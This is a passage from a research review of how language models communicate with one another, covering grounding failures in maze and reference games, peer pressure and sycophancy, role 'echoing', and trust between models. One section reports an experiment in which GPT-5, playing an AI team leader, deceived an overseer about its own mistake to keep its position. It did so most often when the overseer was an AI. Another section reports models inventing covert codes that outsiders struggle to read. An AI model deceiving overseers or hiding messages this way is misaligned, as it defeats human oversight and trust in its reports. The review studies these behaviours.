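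All of these dialogues had human partners and had already ended, so nobody could answer a model's questions, and the experiment couldn't show whether asking them would have helped. The experiment shows that preference training changed a behaviour that people use for grounding, but not that two tuned models would understand each other less well.

### Grounding acts in later models

A follow-up by Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models. Users asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, and the models did so in 2% of theirs. But in a comparison dataset, a person playing the assistant also did so in only 2% of turns, so part of the difference may come from the assistant's role rather than the model.

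Models differ from people more clearly in how often they give overlong answers. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The models also acknowledged more often than people did, the opposite of the earlier result, under a looser definition that counted "I understand" at the start of a longer reply. The size of a "grounding gap" therefore depends a good deal on what researchers count.

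The same team built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 real opening requests. For some, such as "I need to remove a heart", the model should ask what the user means, while others need no question. Seven chat models averaged 23% correct, below the 33% expected from guessing, because they almost always answered straight away. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question and on 2% of the rest. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did no better than the others.

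Shaikh and colleagues did not test base models on RIFTS, and they doubt that tuning is the whole cause. Base models already tend to follow instructions, probably because their training text contains many instructional articles.

Newer models do ask questions when the task allows it. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) let models request clarification before they picked out the item a speaker had described. In one condition, GPT-5 asked on 17% of items. When it had to answer without asking, its accuracy was 87% overall but only 58% on the items it later asked about, so it was asking about items it was more likely to get wrong. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, however, asked about 116 items and gained little from people's answers, so either its questions were poor or it failed to use the answers.

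Rarely involving the partner can also be sensible. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, had models share control of a maze with a person. Models that could reliably solve the maze alone almost never involved the person when doing so had no advantage, but did in about 80% of first decisions when the person had the shorter route. Researchers can distinguish this kind of judgement from neglect by using a task with a measurable result, but not by counting grounding acts.

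### The maze benchmark

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on a maze task that two models must solve together. Each maze is a 6×6 grid with a start, a goal and walls in about 30% of the cells. The researchers make two copies of the map and hide about half the cells in each, so that together the copies show everything. Each model gets one copy. The two discuss the route in ordinary language, and a move takes effect only when both agree to it. They have up to 50 turns, and nobody tells them how to describe the map.

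A system prompt told each model that it was talking to another agent and that the user was only forwarding messages. The researchers worried that tuned models would become too agreeable if the messages were presented as a human user's own.

Because the models choose their own way of naming cells, a third model, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and extracts the moves. A program then tries many possible coordinate systems and takes the most favourable reading. The score is

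$$\frac{a-b}{a}$$

where *a* is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and *b* is the distance to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest path takes 8 steps and the pair stops 2 steps short, the score is (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1, and one that wanders further away than it began scores below 0.

Each model first solved mazes alone, with either the full map or both half-maps in its prompt. The half-map version tested whether a model could combine the information without having to communicate. Half the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and about a third did clearly worse with two half-maps. Nearly all the models did worse when paired with a copy of themselves than they had alone.

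| Two copies of the same model | Average score | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 0.92 | 84% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.85 | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.38 | 5% |

The average score makes the weaker results look better than they are. Two copies of GPT-4.1 mini covered over a third of the distance on average but reached the goal in only 1% of mazes. Grading failures also made some scores slightly too low. GPT-5's few failures came from an unusual way of writing coordinates. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore separately, which the instructions didn't clearly forbid.

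### How pairs lose their way

A conversation between two copies of Grok 3 went wrong within three messages. Both copies started in the top left corner, at (1,1). Only the first copy could see that the cell to the right was open, and only the second could see that the cell below was a wall. The first copy wrote coordinates as row then column, without saying so, and the second wrote them as column then row.

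| Cell | What is there | First copy's name for it | Second copy's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of the start | Open path | (1,2) | (2,1) |
| Below the start | Wall | (2,1) | (1,2) |

The first copy proposed moving right to (1,2). The second replied that (1,2) was a wall, which was true in its own coordinate system, and suggested going down. The first then gave up its correct reading of the map and agreed to go down, into the wall. It had also wrongly listed the cell below as clear, although that cell was hidden on its map. The mismatch was hard to notice because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) have the same coordinates in both systems. A note such as "row first, then column" would probably have prevented it.

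Stronger models often include such a note. In the example that Davidson and colleagues print, o3 opened by listing its whole map row by row and stating that row 0, column 0 was the top left. It then asked about particular hidden cells and where its partner was. GPT-4.1 mini opened by explaining the symbols, saying that it could move right or perhaps down, and asking what its partner could see. It didn't propose a way to name cells and was vague about its own starting position. Many of the smaller models never shared their maps.

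To test whether this matters more generally, the paper uses language models to annotate conversations from 53 pairings. The grounding score adds one point for each model that aligns on the start and goal, one for each that shares its map, and one for each that tries to merge the maps. The pair gets two more points if it reconciles the maps at the beginning, or one if it does so gradually. Dividing the total by 8 gives a score between 0 and 1. For example, if both models align on the start and goal and share their maps, but only one tries to merge the maps and the pair reconciles them gradually, the score is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1)/8 = 0.75.

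Across pairings, the grounding score correlated with the maze score at 0.69. Pairs that planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75 on the maze, compared with 0.47 for pairs that went step by step. But planning ahead helped only pairs that had grounded their maps first, presumably because a pair that hasn't shared its maps can only guess at a long route. In the statistical model, planning ahead added about 0.24 to the maze score at full grounding and nothing measurable at zero grounding. The researchers adjusted for model strength and several other factors, but the data is observational, and they warn that another factor could explain part of the link.

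*CRAFT* (2026) is a reason to take that warning seriously, because it shows that clear individual messages don't guarantee a good joint result. In its coordination task, frontier models scored higher than the other models on spatial grounding (0.83 compared with 0.66) but made less progress on the task (0.39 compared with 0.53).

The losses seem especially large in distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. GPT-5 scored 0.99 with a copy of itself, but its distilled version, GPT-5 nano, scored 0.38. Distillation might preserve the ability to solve a maze better than the tendency to explain one. But distilled models are also small, so it is hard to separate the effect of distillation from that of size. Grok 3 mini, a small model that its developer reportedly built without distillation, scored 0.90, more than twice the full Grok 3's score.

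### Mixed pairs and who starts

When two different models work together, the result depends on which of them writes first.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Stronger starts | Weaker starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | GPT-4.1 mini | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Grok 3 mini | GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.54 | 0.58 |

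The likely reason is that the second model copies the style of the first. When o3 replied to a vague opening from GPT-4.1 mini, it still suggested coordinates, but it no longer laid out its map and only discussed the next few cells. When o3 started, GPT-4.1 mini adopted its coordinates. Davidson and colleagues also tested a repair based on this copying, in which a strong model writes the opening and a weaker one takes over.

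Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. It tended to write short messages, which worked well with a copy of itself but badly with Flash-Lite. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker but wordier model, worked better with Flash-Lite. So the wordiness that preference training may encourage can be useful when the receiver can't infer what a shorter message leaves out.

A strong partner doesn't always help, and two weak models from different companies can do worse together than either does with its own copy. But Claude Sonnet 4 did better with several other models than with itself. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) found a similar advantage for mixed pairs in a negotiation game where two models buy from a limited stock of resources to complete private projects. When their goals conflicted most, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together earned 80% of the best possible joint reward,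 compared with 68% for two copies of GPT-5 mini and 64% for two copies of Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

### What the mazes say about alignment tuning

Models also perform worse together than alone on tasks other than mazes. In Yao and colleagues' game, every model could find the best joint allocation when it worked alone with full information. Even when their goals were fully compatible, two copies of Qwen 3.5 Flash reached that allocation in only 44% of rounds, and two copies of GPT-5 mini in 87%. In *MT-PingEval*, Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues (2026) found that models often did no better in a full conversation than when one summarised its information and the other acted on it.

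*PARLEY* (Hernandez and Wilson, 2026) tested pairs of GPT-4o copies on puzzles in which the information was divided between them. When one copy had to describe a sequence of abstract shapes, the pairs succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 78% to 96% for people in roughly similar studies. When the task was to spot differences between two scenes, the pairs succeeded 80% of the time, about as often as people do.

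It is less clear how much of the drop in the mazes comes from communication. A model working alone can plan the whole route and review it once, while a pair has to agree on every move. If each move in an 8-step path has a 97% chance of being right, the pair finishes without a mistake only 78% of the time (0.97⁸), even if every message is clear. Both solo models and pairs were also told that the game was timed and that they should hurry, which probably hurt pairs more because grounding takes extra messages.

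Tuning is an even less certain explanation, because Davidson and colleagues tested no base models. The best results came from GPT-5, Grok 4 and Grok 3 mini, all heavily tuned chat models, so tuning doesn't prevent good grounding. Weak ability or lack of practice would explain the pattern at least as well. Still, preference training might have harmed GPT-5's grounding while other training made up for the harm.

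Comparing a tuned model with its base version can overturn a plausible explanation that blames tuning. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) studied why models leave out valid options when they have to list every acceptable answer. With the same three examples in the prompt, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B did equally well, and the tuned version did slightly better still in its normal chat format. This is evidence against the suspicion that tuning had taught models to stop early.

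Researchers could add a similar control to the maze benchmark by running the OLMo checkpoints through it with the same sample conversations in every prompt. They would record the share of first messages that state a coordinate system. If preference training makes models worse at establishing common ground, that share should fall after the preference stage, and pairs should hit more walls as a result.

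## How models respond to messages from other models

In one of the failed maze attempts, a copy of Grok 3 read its map correctly but gave in when its partner objected. To respond well, a model has to use what its partner knows without giving up what it knows itself. Researchers test this mostly with multiple-choice questions, because these let them see whether a message moved the model away from a right answer. Several of these tests include base models, so they provide some of the most direct evidence on whether alignment tuning causes the problem.

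### Chat roles

The chat template that a model learns during alignment tuning marks each turn of its input with one of four roles:

- A system turn holds the developer's standing instructions.
- A user turn holds what the person writes.
- An assistant turn holds the model's own earlier replies.
- A tool turn holds results from tools, such as a web search.

A developer has to put another model's message in one of these roles, although none is meant for it. Suppose one model is planning a trip and a second reports that the hotel is full. The report looks like a remark from the traveller in a user turn, a result from the booking system in a tool turn, and the planning model's own earlier conclusion in an assistant turn.

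### Three peers who agree on a wrong answer

Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, measured how much the choice of role matters. They used 400 humanities questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly on its own, with a probability above 80%. For each question, they picked a wrong option and had three other models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) each write a short, persuasive case for it. For example, when asked what Kant considered the only thing good without qualification, Llama chose "a good will" on its own but switched to "right action" after the three models argued for it.

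The prompt ended with the statement that all three models agreed. The researchers then started Llama's answer with "The correct answer is (", so that the next token had to be a letter.

| How the wrong answer arrived | Switched, persuasive arguments | Switched, deliberately weak arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Three named models, tool turn | 98.0% | 99.75% |
| Three named models, assistant turns | 97.75% | 93.0% |
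| Three named models, user turn | 75.75% | 30.25% |
| Three anonymous views, user turn | 81.0% | 45.5% |
| The same, without the claim that all agree | 35.75% | 10.25% |
| One insistent user | 44.0% | not tested |

Llama was much less likely to switch when the arguments in a user turn were nearly nonsensical, but the quality of the arguments made almost no difference in a tool turn. Returning a subagent's report as a tool result is a natural design, but it may therefore lead the receiving model to largely ignore the quality of the report's arguments.

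Saying that the peers all agreed increased the effect a lot, but giving their names did not. Llama switched its answer on 64% of questions even when the prompt included the sentence "The correct answer is X" without mentioning any peers. A good part of the effect may therefore have little to do with other models.

Llama also switched with less agreement among its peers when their messages were in assistant turns rather than a user turn. When three of four peers were wrong, it switched on 60.25% of questions with assistant turns and 12.75% with a user turn. When all four were wrong, the rates were 97.5% and 80.25%.

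The exact percentages depend on how switches were measured. Kumarappan and Mujoo inferred switches from the model's internal state at layer 25 of 32. They counted a switch when that state was closer to the typical pattern for the wrong answer than to the pattern for the right one. When they removed the opening words that forced the model to answer with a letter, the switch rate with four wrong peers fell from 80% to 68%. When they recalibrated this version of the measure on five times as many questions, that rate fell to 49%, while the rate with no wrong peers rose from 8% to 39%. The order of the conditions is probably more reliable than the exact rates, and a model that reasons before it answers might behave differently.

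Switching isn't always a mistake either. Suppose a receiver is 90% sure of its answer to a question with four options, and each of three peers is right 70% of the time and picks any particular wrong option 10% of the time. If the peers' errors are independent and all three name the same other option, that option is about 92% likely to be right, and the receiver should switch. The study used only questions on which Llama was right and the peers' favoured answer was wrong, so it couldn't credit a model for trusting its peers when that trust was justified. But a receiver that weighed evidence would not treat nonsense in a tool turn as proof.

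### The same pressure on base models

Kumarappan and Mujoo then compared base and tuned versions of four models under three kinds of pressure. On questions that both versions had answered confidently on their own, the base model changed its answer at least as often as the tuned one in 10 of the 12 comparisons. They conclude that the weakness comes from pretraining.

They also report rates for each version on all the questions it had answered confidently itself:

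| Base / tuned | Named peers, user turn | Anonymous peers, user turn | Named peers, assistant turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% / 76% | 91% / 81% | 100% / 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% / 87% | 74% / 57% | 96% / 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% / 15% | 50% / 25% | 57% / 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5% / 8% | 8% / 11% | 92% / 43% |

On these less well matched figures, the base model switched at least as often as the tuned model in 8 of 12 cases, but the differences between model families are more striking. Tuning seems to have made Gemma much more resistant to named peers and Mistral much less resistant. Qwen hardly gave in to peers whose messages appeared in a user turn, either before or after tuning.

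This is good evidence that a model can give in to its peers without alignment tuning. It doesn't show that tuning is harmless, because some tuned versions did worse and, as later work found, a switching rate mixes two things that tuning may change separately. The rates also may not carry over to the strongest current models, since all the models tested were small. Kumarappan and Mujoo chose this size because developers often use small models in multi-agent systems to save money.

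### Where the influence enters and how one dissenter blocks it

Kumarappan and Mujoo used activation patching to find where in Llama the peers' messages change the answer. They ran the model once with the question alone and once with the peers' messages added. Then they copied its internal state from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and checked whether the right answer became likely again.

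Copying the state at layers 10 to 12 had no effect, presumably because later layers could still read the peers' messages. Copying at layer 14 recovered over a third of the lost probability, and copying at layer 18 or above recovered about 97%. The influence therefore enters between layers 14 and 18, where attention brings information from the messages to the position where the model answers. Mistral showed the same pattern at the same layers.

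In the base models, the wrong answer overtook the right one within about two layers of where it did in the tuned versions. This suggests that, as with agreement with a stated opinion, tuning adjusts an existing mechanism rather than building a new one.

Replacing one of the three wrong peers with one that argued for the right answer reduced switching from 75.75% to 5.25% in a user turn, from 97.75% to 24.5% in assistant turns, and from 97.75% to 44.25% in a tool turn. A peer that stated the right answer without giving reasons achieved 80% to 90% of that reduction.

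A system prompt telling Llama to be sceptical of claims about other models' answers reduced switching from 76% to 11% when a user turn named peers, but only from 64% to 50% for the bare sentence with no peers.

The dissenter is hard to use in practice because developers, unlike the researchers, usually don't know the right answer. A dissenter with a wrong answer might stop a receiver from accepting a correction it needs. It would be more practical to have several models answer before they read each other's work, so that any real disagreement reaches the receiver.

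### How preference training can still amplify agreement

Many researchers hold that preference training makes models sycophantic, meaning that they endorse a user's stated belief even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this should happen. Let π_start be the model before preference training and *r* the learned reward. Ideal training gives each reply *y* to a prompt *x* a probability proportional to

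$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here a larger β means that training pushes harder towards high rewards, the reverse of its role in the DPO loss. If *p* is the starting probability that the model endorses the user's false belief, training changes that probability by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where *m*₁ is the average of e^{βr} over replies that agree with the user, *m*₀ is the average over replies that correct the user, and *Z* is the average over all replies.

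Suppose the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, β is 1, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting. Then *m*₁ is 2.72, *m*₀ is 1 and *Z* is 1.34, so after training the model agrees about 40% of the time. If the rewards are swapped, it agrees about 8% of the time. If it starts at 1% and the reward favours agreement, it reaches only about 3%. Preference training can therefore amplify a tendency to agree, but only if the model already has that tendency and the reward favours agreement.

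Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than it was before that training.

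This is compatible with the result for base models because the two studies compare different training stages. For example, a base model might give in to a wrong claim 60% of the time, training on demonstrations might lower this to 30%, and preference training might raise it to 40%. Preference training would then have amplified the problem, but the finished model would still give in less often than its base model. The claims in the two studies also come from different sources. Reward models learn from replies to users, and a habit of agreeing with users may only partly carry over to agreeing with other models.

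### Suggestions before an answer and objections after it

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed explanation in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lineages on multiple-choice questions and measured what they call the lead and the push. The lead is how strongly, on a logarithmic scale, the model favours its own answer over the suggested one before it sees any suggestion. The push is how much of that lead a suggestion removes.

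Suppose a base model favours the right answer by 1.5 units and its tuned version favours it by 6. If somebody suggests a wrong answer and this reduces both leads by 2 units, only the base model switches. Yao and colleagues found that post-training multiplied the typical lead by about 2 to 20.

This complicates the comparison by Kumarappan and Mujoo. Their base and tuned models both had to be over 80% confident, but the tuned ones were probably further above that threshold. Tuned models may therefore have switched less often because they were more certain, not because they gave their peers' claims less weight.

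A wrong suggestion placed before the question influenced all the base models, and more so if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. This ranking of sources mostly stayed the same after tuning. When the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" came after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their right answers. Released tuned models gave up more than half of the answers they held loosely and between 6% and 52% of the ones they held most firmly.

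Tuned models changed their answers even more often when an objection named another answer. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, they gave X on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their own answer, they changed their answer on 61% to 100% of those questions.

Yao and colleagues sent these objections as user messages, but a developer running a debate may well send a peer's criticism the same way. Their result is therefore the strongest evidence so far that tuning can make a model worse at receiving messages than its base version. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in two-turn conversations with single-letter answers.

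However, this evidence doesn't show that training on human preferences is specifically responsible. The Tülu 3 models gave in most often after training on demonstrations, and DPO reduced this. OLMo 2 gave in more often after each training stage.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, also found a large change at the demonstration stage. They used seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's guess, wrong worked examples and a fake earlier answer in an assistant turn. The share of known questions on which OLMo 2 followed the cue rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after the demonstration stage.

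Their results for base models contradict those of Kumarappan and Mujoo more directly. Four of the five base models switched answers on fewer than 5% as many questions as their tuned versions did. These four included the same Llama, Mistral and Gemma models that had readily given in to three peers. Only Qwen's base model switched more often than its tuned version.

It is unclear why the studies disagree. Three persuasive arguments and a claim of agreement are a much stronger influence than most of Gupta and colleagues' cues, but Yao and colleagues found that base models also respond to a single suggestion. Prompt wording may explain some of the difference, since base models are sensitive to how a prompt leads into the answer. Until somebody runs both sets of prompts through the same code, it seems too strong to claim either that base models are just as susceptible or that they barely respond.

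### Echoing

A receiver can also adopt its partner's role. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025), in *Echoing*, ran more than 2,500 conversations across 66 configurations of models and prompts, mostly between a customer agent and a seller agent. Each agent had its own goals, private information and tools. In one conversation, a customer agent meant to negotiate for a hotel room began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel agent accepted it without questioning the switch.

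In this behavior, called echoing, an agent abandons its assigned identity and mirrors its partner's. GPT-4o judged whether echoing had occurred, and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations. Echoing rates varied widely between models and between the three commercial settings: car sales, hotel booking and supply-chain purchasing.

| Customer agent's model | Conversations with echoing |
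|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-4o | 17–58%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13%, depending on the setting |
| GPT-5 | 2–10%, depending on the setting |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average |

Echoing usually began after about seven turns. The researchers looked for it only in conversations that ended in a completed deal, which made up 93% of the total. Echoing is easy to miss because a developer who counts bookings would record a success even if the customer's agent had spent half the conversation selling.

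Shekkizhar and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **More reasoning:** Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations, compared with 37.7% for models without reasoning. Low, medium and high effort gave nearly identical results.
- **A clearer prompt:** Telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer, and was not responsible for the hotel's success, helped some models. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 60%.
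- **Reminders of the role:** Refreshing each agent's identity during the conversation made the exchange disordered.
- **A role field:** Each agent had to state its role in one field and write its message in another, and only the message went to the partner. Echoing fell to 9% on average in GPT and Claude Sonnet models.

The last result is promising, but the 9% isn't directly comparable with the overall rates above. The test left out the Gemini models, which included the worst performer, because of technical problems with structured output.

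Echoing is plausibly linked to alignment tuning. Chat models learn to serve customers, so a model playing the customer has to act against its usual role, and the chat format will often put the seller's words in the user's slot. Customer agents echoed more often than sellers. In a medical consultation, where the roles are further apart, most models never echoed. But GPT-5 and the Llama models are also tuned assistants and rarely echoed in the commercial settings, so the details of tuning must matter a good deal. The study also tested no base models.

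### Trust in other models and in their writing

Four tuned models deferred less to other language models than to human experts in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026). Each model received yes/no questions together with the supposed answers of nine friends, nine human experts or nine other language models. On reading-comprehension questions, the models followed wrong experts 36.5% of the time and wrong language models 16%. On questions that needed several steps of reasoning, the figures were 39% and 15.5%. Friends had about as much influence as other models.

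When one expert and one language model disagreed, 81% to 95% of the changes of mind were towards the expert's answer, depending on the type of question. When a friend replaced the expert, most changes were towards the language model's answer. Models therefore don't seem to give special trust or distrust to a source labelled "AI". They trust it much less than an "expert" and about as much as an ordinary person.

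Models' stated trust may differ from their behavior. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but preferred the algorithm when they had to bet on one. Even in the task where this preference was weakest, predicting heart disease, they chose the algorithm 52.8% of the time and the human 34.6%. These results don't directly contradict those of Bajaj and Tiganj, because an algorithm that makes predictions isn't the same as a chat partner.

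Models favour text that other models have written, even when it isn't labelled as model-written. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a reanalysis, reports that the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time. The human comparison was small, and its designers called it preliminary.

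Żatuchin also checked whether each model favoured its own writing. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from the text's general appeal and the model's general taste, and the uncertainty range included zero. The study could have detected an advantage of about 4 points or more. The models therefore seem to like the same style rather than recognise their own writing.

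This weakens one version of the argument against tuning, that models tend to reject the prose it teaches them to write. However, a reader may choose a description without being able to act on it.

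## How messages between models differ from messages to people

Models may prefer each other's prose, and they may also write differently when told that the reader is a model. The cleanest test keeps the writer and the task the same and changes only the stated reader. Most researchers have instead compared pairs of models with pairs of people, which changes the writer too. Others have collected agents' online posts, where the prompt, topic and purpose can all differ.

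### When only the stated reader changes

In an informal experiment from 2026, GPT-5 played Alex, an AI team leader at an analytics firm. Alex had wrongly dismissed a warning, which led to a failure, and had to explain the failure to an overseer. Alex could lose its position if it reported honestly. Only Alex had the data that revealed the mistake, and the prompt made clear that the overseer would believe the report without an audit. In some versions, a director told Alex about the review but took no part in it.

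| Overseer | Director | Reports in which Alex deceived the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | None | 56% |
| AI | None | 94% |
| AI | AI | 90% |
| AI | Person | 58% |

GPT-5 seems to have responded more to whether a person was behind the review than to who would read the report. The gap between human and AI evaluators was similar in a second scenario, in which Alex could inflate its team's performance figures.

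With a human overseer, Alex's lies only left out its mistake or made the process sound automatic. With an AI overseer, about half of its lies went further, for example by claiming a review that never happened. These counts are rough because they come from about 20 transcripts per condition.

The results fit the idea that alignment tuning taught GPT-5 to be honest with people in particular, and that this honesty carried over only partly to other models. But the experiment included no base model. Only GPT-5 gave usable results, because newer Claude and GPT models too often suspected a test and an older Claude model lied in at least 95% of runs in every condition. The experiment measured only honesty, though the same design would work for length, vocabulary and clarity.

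### Pairs of models and pairs of people

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, used a reference game with tangrams, figures made of simple geometric shapes. Over 50 rounds, partners took turns describing one of ten figures. After each round, both learned which figure the sender had meant and which the receiver had picked. GPT-5 got the same instructions as the people, which referred to the other player only as a "partner".

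| | Two people | Person and GPT-5 | Two copies of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, early → late | 81% → 93% | 54% → 70% | 56% → 99% |
| Words per description, early → late | 20 → 6 | about 30 by the end | 58 → 56 |
| Descriptions that used only analogy | 68% | 24% | 5% |
| Descriptions that used only geometry | 12% | 23% | 38% |

The two copies ended up more accurate than two people but used about nine times as many words. They listed triangles and angles where people would say something like "the ice skater". Their wording also became stable, and by the end it overlapped between rounds about twice as much as people's did. Their low accuracy at the start suggests that they worked out these descriptions during the game rather than sharing them from the beginning.

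Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 did worst. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people. In most pairings, senders reused more of a description if it had worked the last time, but there was no clear sign of this when GPT-5 described figures to a person. The average of 30 words covers messages in both directions, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 wrote more briefly for people than for a copy of itself.

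In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to use analogies and shorten its descriptions over time. Two copies of the model then wrote about as briefly as people and stayed very accurate, so the extra 50 words had been unnecessary. Mixed pairs improved a little but remained less accurate than human pairs.

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that model pairs got worse with practice. In each of four rounds, a director described 12 baskets, and a matcher had to pick them out of a set of 16 and put them in order. The partners could talk freely. Accuracy rose from 80% to over 90% for pairs of people, but fell from 92% to 77% for pairs of GPT-5.2 copies. The copies used about three times as many words as people in the first round and did not use fewer in later rounds. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy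 started at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round.

The copies also confirmed too much. A human matcher would reply "got it", but GPT-5.2 repeated the basket's whole description and said which slot it had put the basket in. The prompt suggested confirming when necessary, yet in some games the copies asked for confirmation in every turn. Shaikh and colleagues found the opposite problem in GPT-3.5, which used too few grounding acts. The extra confirmation didn't help much. Sometimes the matcher asked a question, got a suitable answer and still chose the wrong basket.

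The falling accuracy may have little to do with language. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 occasionally described the baskets in the wrong order when its reasoning setting was off. With reasoning on, the copies still placed 92% to 100% of the baskets correctly in the last round. Zeng and colleagues see no evidence of growing common ground in these games because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but a pair that starts above 90% has little room to improve. They ran each of these versions at most twice, so a single misplaced basket noticeably changes the accuracy.

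Pairs of different models struggled to work together. In the last round, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro placed 50% of the baskets correctly, whichever model directed. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 placed 8% correctly with one model directing and 63% with the roles swapped. This evidence is limited, but it suggests that copies of a model do well together because they share habits that different models don't.

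*Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* compared five models with people over six rounds. The models' accuracy stayed between 10% and 30%, while people improved from 78% to 96%. The first descriptions of the shapes seemed largely accurate, so the models may have had trouble matching the words to the shapes.

Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model and the game. Wordiness is more consistent, at least in the OpenAI models. GPT-5.2 kept writing long descriptions even though its prompt asked for concise ones. Jones and colleagues suggest this is because people have to make an effort to produce words, while models have no built-in reason to use fewer. Some preference training also favors longer responses, which would add to the wordiness, but none of these studies tested a base model.

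### Codes that models invent on request

In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can replace ordinary English with a language that suits them better. A sender looked at ten images, invented a language for them and used it to describe one. Under some prompts the language had to be efficient, and under others it had to be covert, so that an outsider wouldn't understand it.

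GPT-4o's efficient languages were mostly short word lists, with roughly one entry per image. In one of them, a "zorp" was a matte cylinder, a "plok" was a small cube, and a "snarp" was a zorp close to a plok. For pictures of flags, a receiver that knew about the code picked the right flag 89% of the time from descriptions of about ten characters, compared with 79% for ordinary language of the same length. This comparison leaves out the text needed to explain the word list. If the sender has to write out the list first, the pair saves text only after many messages.

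GPT-4o also invented words without being asked to. When it had to describe an image in a single word of ordinary language, 46% of its words for flags were new, as were 64% of its words for scenes of simple objects. For photographs, it invented words such as "Surfdog". When it was allowed two words, it almost never invented any. Strong pressure to be brief may therefore be enough to produce private vocabulary.

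Carmeli and colleagues tested how well outsiders follow these codes by giving 15 people and four models GPT-4o's descriptions of invented flags, but not the word lists. Guessing at random would be right 10% of the time.

| Reader | Ordinary language, up to five words | Efficient code, one word | Covert code, up to five words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 85% | 43% | 31% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% | 33% |
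| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% | 53% |

Part of the drop for the efficient code comes from its one-word limit, which would make messages harder to follow in any language. The covert code is a fairer comparison with ordinary language. People followed it about as well as the average model did, but another copy of GPT-4o did much better. When models first invented their own covert code for the same flags, without seeing the sender's, the GPT-4o copy was right 71% of the time, compared with 43% for Qwen and 22% for Pixtral. As with the baskets, mainly copies of the same model had the advantage.

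### What agents post in public

Collections of agents' posts are the weakest evidence, because they rarely show whether a message helped anyone complete a task. In *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), comments in model-written discussions of 120 posts averaged 79 words, compared with 34 in human discussions of the same posts. The average dropped to 36 words when prompts gave the models personas, so the default length is easy to change. The models were also politer, with their comments scoring about 0.03 for toxicity, compared with 0.108 for people's.

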